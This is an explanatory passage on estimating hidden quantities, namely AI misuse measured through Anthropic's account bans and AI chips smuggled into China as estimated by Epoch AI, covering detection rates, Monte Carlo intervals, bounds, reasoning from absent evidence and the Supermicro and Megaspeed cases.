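# Estimating hidden AI misuse and unreported AI computing power

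## What can be known about a quantity nobody observes

A hidden quantity is an amount that exists but that no record or sensor counts directly. Several matter for policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has counted the frauds that criminals have committed with the help of a chatbot, or the AI chips that smugglers have brought into China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, set out to estimate the number of smuggled chips. Researchers can still learn something about such amounts, using methods partly borrowed from the study of corporate fraud and tax evasion.

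One AI company's enforcement figures show why hidden misuse is hard to estimate. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The appeals allow only a rough estimate of how often the company banned the wrong account, since most banned users never appealed. None of these figures can be used to estimate how many abusive accounts the company missed, because they exclude accounts that nobody flagged.

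Anthropic's counts of banned accounts do not show how much misuse has changed. The company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, January 2026). The number then grew almost eightfold within six months. Misuse may have grown that much, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it or stricter about rules it used to enforce loosely, or a few operators may have opened accounts in bulk. Anthropic publishes a single total for breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, so an outsider cannot tell these explanations apart.

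### Misuse, unreported compute and who needs the figures

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), define misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm, for example by developing weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or making sexual images of real people without their consent. A person in an unsupported country who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet breaks Anthropic's rules and may lose the account, but does not misuse the model in this sense. Much the same estimation methods apply to a milder kind of misuse, breaking a disclosure rule, as when a scientist passes off a model's text as their own.

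The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that fraud is often deliberately concealed, and that reports of it do not always identify the model involved. Visibility also depends on where the model runs. The operator of a hosted AI service can inspect the traffic through its servers. But anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and no operator sees that use.

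In AI research, "compute" means computing power, and AI chips are processors that perform the very many parallel calculations AI models require. Undeclared compute is compute that its owner has not reported to the body entitled to know about it, such as a customs authority or the inspectors of an international agreement. The compute a developer owns can differ from the compute it uses, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* treats the two as separate quantities. Even a complete register of chip owners therefore might not show who had trained which models.

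Regulators need figures on smuggling to judge whether an export control is working. Negotiators of a treaty limiting AI would want to know how much compute a country could hide before anyone noticed. AI companies need to know how much misuse now gets past their filters to decide how strict to make them, since the filters also block some legitimate users. Forecasters base their predictions partly on compute, which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats as one of the key inputs to AI progress. An error in the assumed stock of chips therefore carries over into those predictions.

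Few of these people can wait for good data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large team of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, but finds that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. It calls the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

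### Units of computing power

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Researchers measure the size of a training run, in which a developer fits a model to a large body of data, by the total number of FLOP it uses. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on longer 16-bit numbers, so a quoted speed is hard to interpret without the number format. Chips also usually run well below their peak speed. If 1,000 H100s run for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they perform 1,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴, operations (FLOP).

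Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them can mislead. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, and converts other chips by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds with the H100's. For example, 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, equal only 126 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts of electricity, not counting the overheads of servers and buildings.

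H100-equivalents compare chips by peak arithmetic speed, which leaves out a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Both affect how fast it can run a finished model, so two stockpiles of 10,000 H100-equivalents each may differ a good deal in what their owners can do with them. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index that takes memory and connections into account.

### Point estimates, intervals and bounds

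Suppose an analyst estimates that a country holds about 4,000 undeclared AI chips. This is a point estimate, a single best value, and it does not show how far the true number might be from 4,000. An interval shows that uncertainty. If the analyst gives a 90% interval of 1,500 to 9,000, they think there is a 90% chance that the true number is in that range.

A bound is a value that the hidden quantity cannot exceed, or cannot fall below, if stated assumptions hold. If manufacturers have made 100,000 chips of the relevant kind and the analyst can locate 80,000 of them outside the country or in its declared data centres, then the country has at most 20,000 undeclared ones. The real number may be far lower, but the analyst can calculate this limit without estimating how successful smugglers are. The bound is valid only if the production figure includes every factory's output and the 80,000 chips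 are where the records place them.

The true value can exceed the upper end of a 90% interval, though readers often treat that end as a maximum. Even when an analyst judges uncertainty perfectly, the true value falls outside the interval one time in ten. A count of known cases is a lower bound only if all the cases are real, and some are not, as Anthropic's 42,000 reversed bans show.

### Observed cases and the detection rate

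The detection rate is the share of all true cases, or of their volume, that has come to light. It connects what investigators have seen with what exists:

true total = observed cases ÷ detection rate

With 1,000 observed cases, all of them genuine, the formula gives these totals:

| Detection rate | True total | Undetected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,250 | 250 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 4,000 | 3,000 |
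| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The evidence is identical in every row. Only the assumption about detection changes, and the total changes by a factor of eight. The damage is also uneven. Lowering the assumed rate from 80% to 70% adds about 180 cases to the total, while lowering it from 20% to 10% adds 5,000. An analyst who believes that most cases surface can afford to be careless about the exact rate. One who believes that few do cannot. (If some of the observed cases are false, they have to come out before the division: with 900 genuine cases and a rate of 25%, the total is 3,600.)

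The arithmetic is easy, but the rate is hard to find. It is the number of observed cases divided by the true total, which is unknown, so the rate must come from a source other than the count itself.

The same formula shows why a rising number of bans is weak evidence that misuse is growing. Assume, for the arithmetic only, that every account Anthropic banned was a case of misuse. A constant 14.5 million abusive accounts per half-year would have produced 1.45 million bans at a detection rate of 10%, and 11.4 million at a rate of 79%. The jump between the two periods is therefore as compatible with no growth in misuse as it is with an unchanged detection rate and nearly eight times as much misuse.

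Counting cases and measuring volume can give very different rates. If nine smugglers move 100 chips each, a tenth moves 9,100, and the police catch only the tenth, they have detected 10% of the smugglers and 91% of the chips. A similar gap may exist in AI services. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. No one can convert that share of revenue into a share of accounts without knowing how much the violators spent.

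An analyst also cannot infer the make-up of the hidden cases from the published ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and cautions that the company chose the most notable and novel of them, which are not typical. The cases show that certain kinds of misuse occur, but they cannot be used to calculate how common each kind is.

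### Monte Carlo simulation

An analyst who is unsure of the detection rate can use a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how that uncertainty affects the total. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from the range the analyst considers plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The median, or middle result, is the point estimate. Removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results leaves a 90% interval.

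If the detection rate for the same 1,000 observed cases could lie anywhere between 10% and 80%, with every value equally likely, the median estimate of the total is about 2,200, and the 90% interval runs from 1,300 to 7,400. If each doubling within those limits is equally likely instead, the rate has the same chance of falling between 10% and 20% as between 20% and 40%, or between 40% and 80%. The median then rises to about 3,500, and the 90% interval runs from 1,400 to 9,000. The observed cases are the same in both calculations. The two assumptions are different ways of expressing the same ignorance about the detection rate, and neither is obviously wrong. Running more simulation draws smooths the results but adds no information about that rate.

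Simulations can also produce intervals that are too narrow if they treat related errors as independent. Suppose a total is the sum of three parts, each uncertain by 1,000 in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, highs and lows partly cancel and the sum is uncertain by about 1,700. If all three errors share a cause, such as a police force that is worse than the analyst thinks, the uncertainty is the full 3,000. The analyst has to make the simulated errors move together to capture this.

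### Three techniques

A consistency check compares two or more records or estimates that should agree if all are right. If customs records show 10,000 AI chips entering a country, but its data centres report only 7,000 and no chips have left, the check reveals a gap of 3,000 but not its cause. The chips could be in a secret facility or a warehouse, or a clerk could have entered one shipment twice. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only when the records are independent. If the data centres copied their numbers from the customs forms, the two would match even if the forms were wrong. Agreement between two estimates with very wide intervals is also weak evidence, because the intervals will overlap almost regardless of the truth.

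Channel decomposition splits a hidden total into the routes that could contribute to it and estimates the amount from each. An analyst might estimate that a country obtained 2,000 undeclared chips through smugglers, 1,000 through importers who understated their legal purchases and 500 from a domestic factory that kept some output off its books, for a total of 3,500. Each number is easier to argue about than the total because different evidence is relevant to each. The total is too low if the analyst has forgotten a route, and it includes some chips twice if the smugglers bought theirs from the dishonest importers.

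An implausibility test rejects a claimed amount because it would need inputs that do not exist or would have left traces that are absent. Suppose someone claims a warehouse contains 100,000 H100s running at full power. Each draws about 700 watts, so the chips alone need 70 megawatts. If the grid connection supplies 5 megawatts and the site has no other power source, the claim is false. Missing traces are weaker evidence than missing inputs, since traces can fail to appear for several reasons.

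### Arguing from silence

To reason from missing traces is to argue from silence. The absence of traces counts against a claim only as far as traces would have been likely had the claim been true. The strength of the argument is a ratio of two probabilities:

P(no trace, if the claim is true) ÷ P(no trace, if the claim is false)

If the ratio is 1, silence is not evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly silence counts against the claim. In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey uses unicorns as an example. People have explored most of the world's land, and he estimates a 99% chance that they would have found unicorns if any existed. The probability of finding none is therefore 1% if unicorns exist and 100% if they don't, which gives a ratio of 0.01, or 100 to 1 against unicorns.

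Real searches are less thorough. Analysts might, for example, search satellite images for an undeclared data centre that they think is 30% likely to exist. Suppose they have an 80% chance of spotting it if it exists, and a 5% chance of mistaking another building for it if it does not. The probability of finding nothing is then 20% if the data centre exists and 95% if it does not, a ratio of about 0.21. Multiplying the initial odds of 3 to 7 by this ratio gives odds of about 0.09 to 1, so a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the data centre exists from 30% to 8%. If the images were so poor that the chance of spotting it was only 10%, the ratio would be 90% ÷ 95% and the probability would fall only to 29%.

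*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out when this reasoning is legitimate. Someone must have searched. A person who never looks outside will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear has visited, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The reasoner must also use everything known about how traces arise and disappear. In Stephens's example, if a friend in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it is not evidence that no bear came.

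Like that friend, smugglers and the builders of secret data centres have a motive to hide, and theirs is stronger. The analyst has to estimate the chance that a trace remains after they have tried to remove it, which is usually much lower than the chance of a trace from somebody who is not hiding. Hiding also makes repeated searches less useful than they seem. Two independent satellite searches like the one above that found nothing would lower the probability of the data centre to about 2%. But if its builders put it underground, both searches would miss it, so the second would add almost nothing to the first.

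## AI chips smuggled into China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers evade them by buying chips through companies in countries where the sale is legal. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one such order. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website, and rented space in a local data centre to fool any Nvidia inspectors. The chips went on to China some weeks later.

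In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The share would be roughly a fifth at the bottom of the interval, while at the top smugglers would have supplied more than legal imports and Chinese factories combined.

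Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from chips that went missing outside China, and the resale estimate starts from the market inside China.

### The alleged diversions

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The server maker Supermicro, with about 141,000, and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, with about 111,000, make up nine-tenths of that. The other ten range from a college student with six older chips to a company with about 10,000.

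In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that from 2024 on, the defendants allegedly arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian firm identified in court papers only as "Company-1". The servers allegedly often went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Company-1, and finally through brokers to buyers in China, in unmarked boxes. Supermicro said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation.

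The indictment gives a dollar value of $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI estimated to be about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, in order to convert it into computing power. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100, and equals about 2.5 H100s. If the other half were H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, the total would be 40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000, or 140,000 H100-equivalents. The result depends heavily on the assumed mix, since the same number of chips with no B200s would equal only 80,000 H100s.

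### From allegations to a total

Allegations can be false or exaggerated, and chips that leave the legal supply chain may never reach China. To account for false or exaggerated allegations, Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the alleged volume is accurate (90% interval 61% to 94%). To account for chips that may not have reached China, it uses a separate range for each big case. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest that prosecutors think most of the servers in the case did. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, it uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips.

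Orders can far exceed the number of chips that reach China. In a smaller case, the owner of a company called Hao Global at first agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wire China, which cites his plea agreement. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that prosecutors believe reached China.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, for which Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, leaning on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The calculation can be roughly reproduced from the middle of each range. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is 106,000, half of the Megaspeed figure is 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000. Taking 80% of the sum leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents, which gives these totals:

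| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation draws from each full range and gives a somewhat lower median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table varies only the detection rate, yet its estimates span almost all of that interval, so better evidence about Supermicro or Megaspeed would do little to narrow it.

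Epoch AI's text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but one of its footnotes gives 10% to 60%. It is not clear which interval the simulation used. The choice mainly affects the low end of the estimate, as the first two rows of the table show. Both intervals have the same lower bound of 10%, which produces the very large totals.

The detection rate could plausibly be high or low. Epoch AI points out that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment, since one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Grunewald and Fist, however, describe very limited enforcement capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls within the US Commerce Department, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law limits its inquiries inside China. Researchers were able to trace Western chips in Russia's weapons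 because Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage, but nobody gathers comparable evidence from Chinese data centres.

If the detection rate is 25% and the total is 530,000 H100-equivalents, about 400,000 remain undetected. That is nearly three more schemes as large as the one alleged at Supermicro, or about 170 orders like the 2,400 H100s that passed through Malaysia. A few more giant schemes seem hard to hide, particularly as Megaspeed was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Many medium-sized schemes are easier to believe. This does not rule out a rate of 25%, but it makes 10% look rather low, since the undetected part would then be nine times the size of everything in the adjusted list.

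Investigations also take time. According to Raj's *Explained*, US officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025. Journalists did not report the gap in its records until around the end of that year. Officials may well know of other cases that are not public, so the publicly known share of smuggling should rise for some years even if enforcement stays the same.

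In the largest case, Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, after Epoch AI had published its estimate, while Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The plea makes it less likely that the whole allegation is false, but it does not establish how many of the servers reached China.

Other evidence has added little to the count. Chinese tax invoices show that Sharetronic obtained about 300 servers with banned chips and sold them to a subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. The case is missing from Epoch AI's list and would add less than 1% to its total.

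C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that works from public records, found even smaller amounts. Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Some of those shipments may have innocent purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that chips often travel for testing and that Vietnam has testing plants. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name explicitly, so it would miss chips declared as "computer parts". Its totals show that these routes exist but are nearly useless for estimating how much moves along them.

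### The market inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so vendors advertise. Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, a method it took from Grunewald and Fist.

The Wall Street Journal counted about 70 vendors and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist started from that count but used a range of 38 to 150, roughly half to double, because some vendors may have nothing to sell or may run several online shops, and the largest may not advertise. The volume per vendor is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist assumed 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

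Both ranges are skewed, so the natural central values are their geometric midpoints, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor. Multiplying these gives about 120,000 chips a year. The two low ends give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the two high ends give 1.8 million.

The assumed volumes are somewhat doubtful. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the news reports imply an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, the low end of their range. At that average, 75 vendors would handle only 15,000 chips. They argue that a few large dealers raise the true average, and the reports do include single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those three orders total 9,200, so 15,000 for the whole market is probably too low. But reaching 120,000 requires large dealers whom reporters mostly did not find. Reporters may also have overstated how many chips a typical dealer handles, because big orders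 make better stories.

Multiplying vendors by sales also risks counting the same chips twice, since one dealer may sell to another, who sells to the final customer. Most of the sellers whom journalists interviewed said they worked with several distributors, so this could matter.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 offers of servers and 75 of single chip cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server offer and 400 per card offer, which implies nearly 100,000 chips in total (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some offers are likely to be fake and stock on one day is not the same as sales in a year. This limits how much the total supports the larger estimates.

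Epoch AI kept the estimate of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 but widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters counted them. It also raised its upper limit on sales per vendor for April to July 2025, when a US ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, drove buyers to smugglers. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China in those months and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million worth.

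In its simulation, Epoch AI assumes that vendors' sales partly rise and fall with the market and partly vary from vendor to vendor. Using one average for the entire market would make the range too wide, and treating the vendors as fully independent would make it too narrow.

Finally, some companies arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. To include these chips, Epoch AI assumes that vendors and brokers handle 82% of the total (90% interval 57% to 96%) and divides its market estimate by that share, which adds about a fifth. The resulting estimate for the resale side has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 230,000 to 2.3 million).

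### Combining the two sides

| | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

To combine the estimates, Epoch AI drew one value from each distribution and averaged them, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still nearer to the resale figure because both distributions have long tails of very high values, and a high draw raises an average more than a low draw lowers it. For instance, a resale draw of 230,000 and a diversion draw of 1.6 million have a simple average of 915,000, which is above both medians.

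The combined interval is narrower than either original because extreme draws rarely coincide. If the two sides are independent, both fall in their top 5% in only about one of every 400 runs. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from about 200,000 to 1.9 million, with a median of about 600,000.

The errors in the two estimates are not entirely independent. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, though they total only about 9,200 H100-equivalents. The Financial Times's $1 billion figure may contain a larger overlap. The newspaper often found Supermicro servers on the black market during the weeks when, according to prosecutors, $510 million of them went to China. Epoch AI says it cannot tell how many of these servers are the same machines. The overlap does not cause double counting, because Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead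 of adding them, but a mistake about those machines would push both estimates in the same direction.

Most of the uncertainty, however, comes from guesses about detection in the diversion estimate and about sales per vendor in the resale estimate. Someone could easily guess too high on one and too low on the other. So the errors are probably closer to independent than to identical, and the interval should be somewhat wider than the published one but narrower than 200,000 to 1.9 million.

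The agreement between the two sides is also weak evidence that either is right, since each interval spans a factor of nine or ten.

### Three estimates with shared inputs

Two earlier estimates came out at a similar size. Grunewald and Fist put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents in all. Epoch AI lines the figures up by year, with 90% intervals in brackets:

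| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates share data and methods, so they are not independent. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is Grunewald and Fist's 140,000 chips, with each treated as one H100, and its additional 312,000 for 2025 comes from a similar simulation. Epoch AI's resale estimate uses Grunewald and Fist's vendor counts and sales ranges. If reporters overstated how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are too high. Only Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from different evidence, though ChinaTalk's 2025 figure also includes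 one of its cases, Supermicro.

The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30% from its earlier value of 240,000 H100-equivalents. An interval of 176,000 to 565,000 seems too narrow for an estimate that can change this much after a single piece of news.

ChinaTalk provides another consistency check, on China's total computing power. It counted chips from every source and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's independent estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese AI models would need, was nearly the same. This agreement hardly tests the smuggling figure, because smuggled chips make up only 16% of the total. If the true amount of smuggled computing power were half as large, the total would fall by 8%, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate.

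### Servers missing from Malaysia's export records

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on detection rates or vendor counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling.

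Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. A smuggler in Malaysia has a reason to lie to customs when exporting the chips, but the buyer in China has less reason to lie when importing them, because trading in them breaks no Chinese law. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with AI chips declared as ordinary electronic goods at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. They linked the same network to at least five cases worth over $25 million. If $1.6 billion worth of chips was smuggled each year in 2024 and 2025 and the flow continued at that pace, these seizures were less than 2% of a year's total.

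But the trade records of two honest countries seldom match, for several reasons:

- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually do not. This typically adds a few per cent, which is trivial here.
- Importers commonly record where goods were made, and exporters where they are going next. A server assembled in Malaysia and sent through Singapore can appear in China's records as a Malaysian import and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore.
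- Goods that pass through a free trade zone on the way to another country may never enter the export statistics.
- The two customs services may file the same machine under different product codes, for instance as a server and as computer parts.

The second and third explanations could account for billions of dollars of the gap. One way to test them is to check whether a similar gap existed before the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. Differences in bookkeeping should have produced one then too, while a gap that opened afterwards would point to smuggling. Another test is to compare Malaysia's recorded exports to Singapore and Hong Kong with the import records of those two places.

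If all $3.2 billion was smuggled AI servers, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Black-market prices can be one and a half times to twice as high, which would reduce the number to between 90,000 and 120,000. Both estimates are below 290,000, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, but they do not contradict it because Malaysia is only one of several routes. Adding either estimate to the alleged cases could count some chips twice, since chips from Supermicro or Megaspeed may have taken the same route.

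### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out AI chips in Southeast Asian data centres to customers including the Chinese company Alibaba. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. Crypto News Navigator, in its account of a Bloomberg investigation, attributes that figure to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors in Megaspeed's data centres. The remaining 50,000 are the chips in Epoch AI's list.

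A residual like this includes every error in both records. The chips could have gone to China, but some might have been in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not catalogue. The customs records show another batch arriving shortly before Bloomberg published, so a few of the missing chips may have only just arrived.

The published figures are also not fully consistent. More than half of the 136,000 imports were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older models. A catalogue of 86,000 chips must therefore include at least 18,000 Blackwells, yet Nvidia's staff reportedly saw only a few thousand on their visits. Those visits may have been earlier or less complete than the catalogue, or Megaspeed may have obtained older chips that are not in the customs data. Until someone explains the discrepancy, 50,000 is best treated as a rough estimate of the gap.

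The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has also said that media reports about it made claims without verifiable evidence, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. The department acted on a risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof, and no court has found that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

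The Megaspeed case affects the overall estimate by more than its 50,000 chips alone would, because Epoch AI divides by the detection rate. In the rough calculation above, half of Megaspeed's missing computing power contributes 55,000 H100-equivalents before the other adjustments. Multiplying that by 80% and dividing by the 25% detection rate gives about 180,000. If the company is innocent, the total falls from 600,000 to a little over 400,000, and if all 50,000 chips went to China, it rises to almost 800,000.

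### Rented computing power

Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. If Megaspeed keeps a server in Malaysia and rents it to Alibaba over the internet, the server does not count, but it would if somebody shipped it to Shenzhen. US rules generally permitted such rentals when Epoch AI published its estimate. For a Chinese developer who wants to train a model, there may be little difference between renting a server abroad and having one in China.

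ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than both its own smuggling estimate and Epoch AI's median, though ChinaTalk calls it its most uncertain number. Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would therefore leave out what may be the largest source of foreign computing power for Chinese AI. Better border enforcement could also lead some buyers to rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them.

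### Forecasts made in 2023

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), an earlier paper by Fist and Grunewald, tried to predict smuggling before there was much to observe. They guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. They thought a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. Their simulation for 2024 gave a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips being smuggled.

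Their later estimate for 2024, about 140,000, is eleven times that median. The forecast may have been far too low, but the later estimate is also a model's output, and nobody has counted the chips that arrived in 2024. The three large orders that reporters documented total 9,200 chips, which is below the forecast's median. The simulation's full range, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, was so wide that almost no later finding could have contradicted it.

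The forecast did better on smugglers' methods. It modelled two pathways, both of which the 2025 paper kept. In the first, many small shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the second, a few cloud companies act as fronts, ordering tens of thousands of chips directly from manufacturers and sending some of them to China. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the small shell companies would matter, a 20% chance that both pathways would, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

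The largest cases found since then look much more like the cloud fronts. Megaspeed is a cloud company, and Company-1 bought directly from a server maker. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) describes Company-1 as a Bangkok firm with a key role in Thailand's national AI programme. If the allegations are true, the pathway judged less likely accounts for about nine-tenths of the volume in Epoch AI's list. Much of that volume dates from 2025, so the odds for 2024 may still have been reasonable. Large schemes are also easier to notice than small ones, so the list may exaggerate their share.

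### Replacing the guess with a sample

The 2023 paper also proposed a way to measure smuggling without making assumptions about detection. Exporters would register every controlled chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would pick some at random and ask their owners to show them at short notice. A smuggled chip would fail the test because its supposed owner could not get it back from China in time.

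The number of inspections depends on the total number of chips S, the number of smuggled chips N that officials want to be able to detect, and the confidence p that they require:

inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of 1 million registered chips have been smuggled, each random pick has a 99% chance of missing the smuggled ones. The chance that 229 picks all miss them is 0.99²²⁹, or 10%. So if 229 inspections find every chip in its place, officials can be 90% confident that fewer than 10,000 are missing. Repeating the check every six months would take about 460 inspections a year.

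The method fails if exporters leave chips off the register or if owners can pass off one chip as another, and it doesn't cover chips smuggled before the register began. Still, a few hundred inspections would bound the amount of future smuggling more reliably than any of the estimates above, which all depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

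## How detection rates are estimated: corporate fraud, tax audits and overlapping lists

Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate for chip smuggling partly on rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling. To estimate such rates, researchers need a way to learn about cases that would normally stay hidden. For corporate fraud, the collapse of an accounting firm once gave them a way to do this. Tax authorities audit people at random, and statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them.

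### Arthur Andersen's former clients

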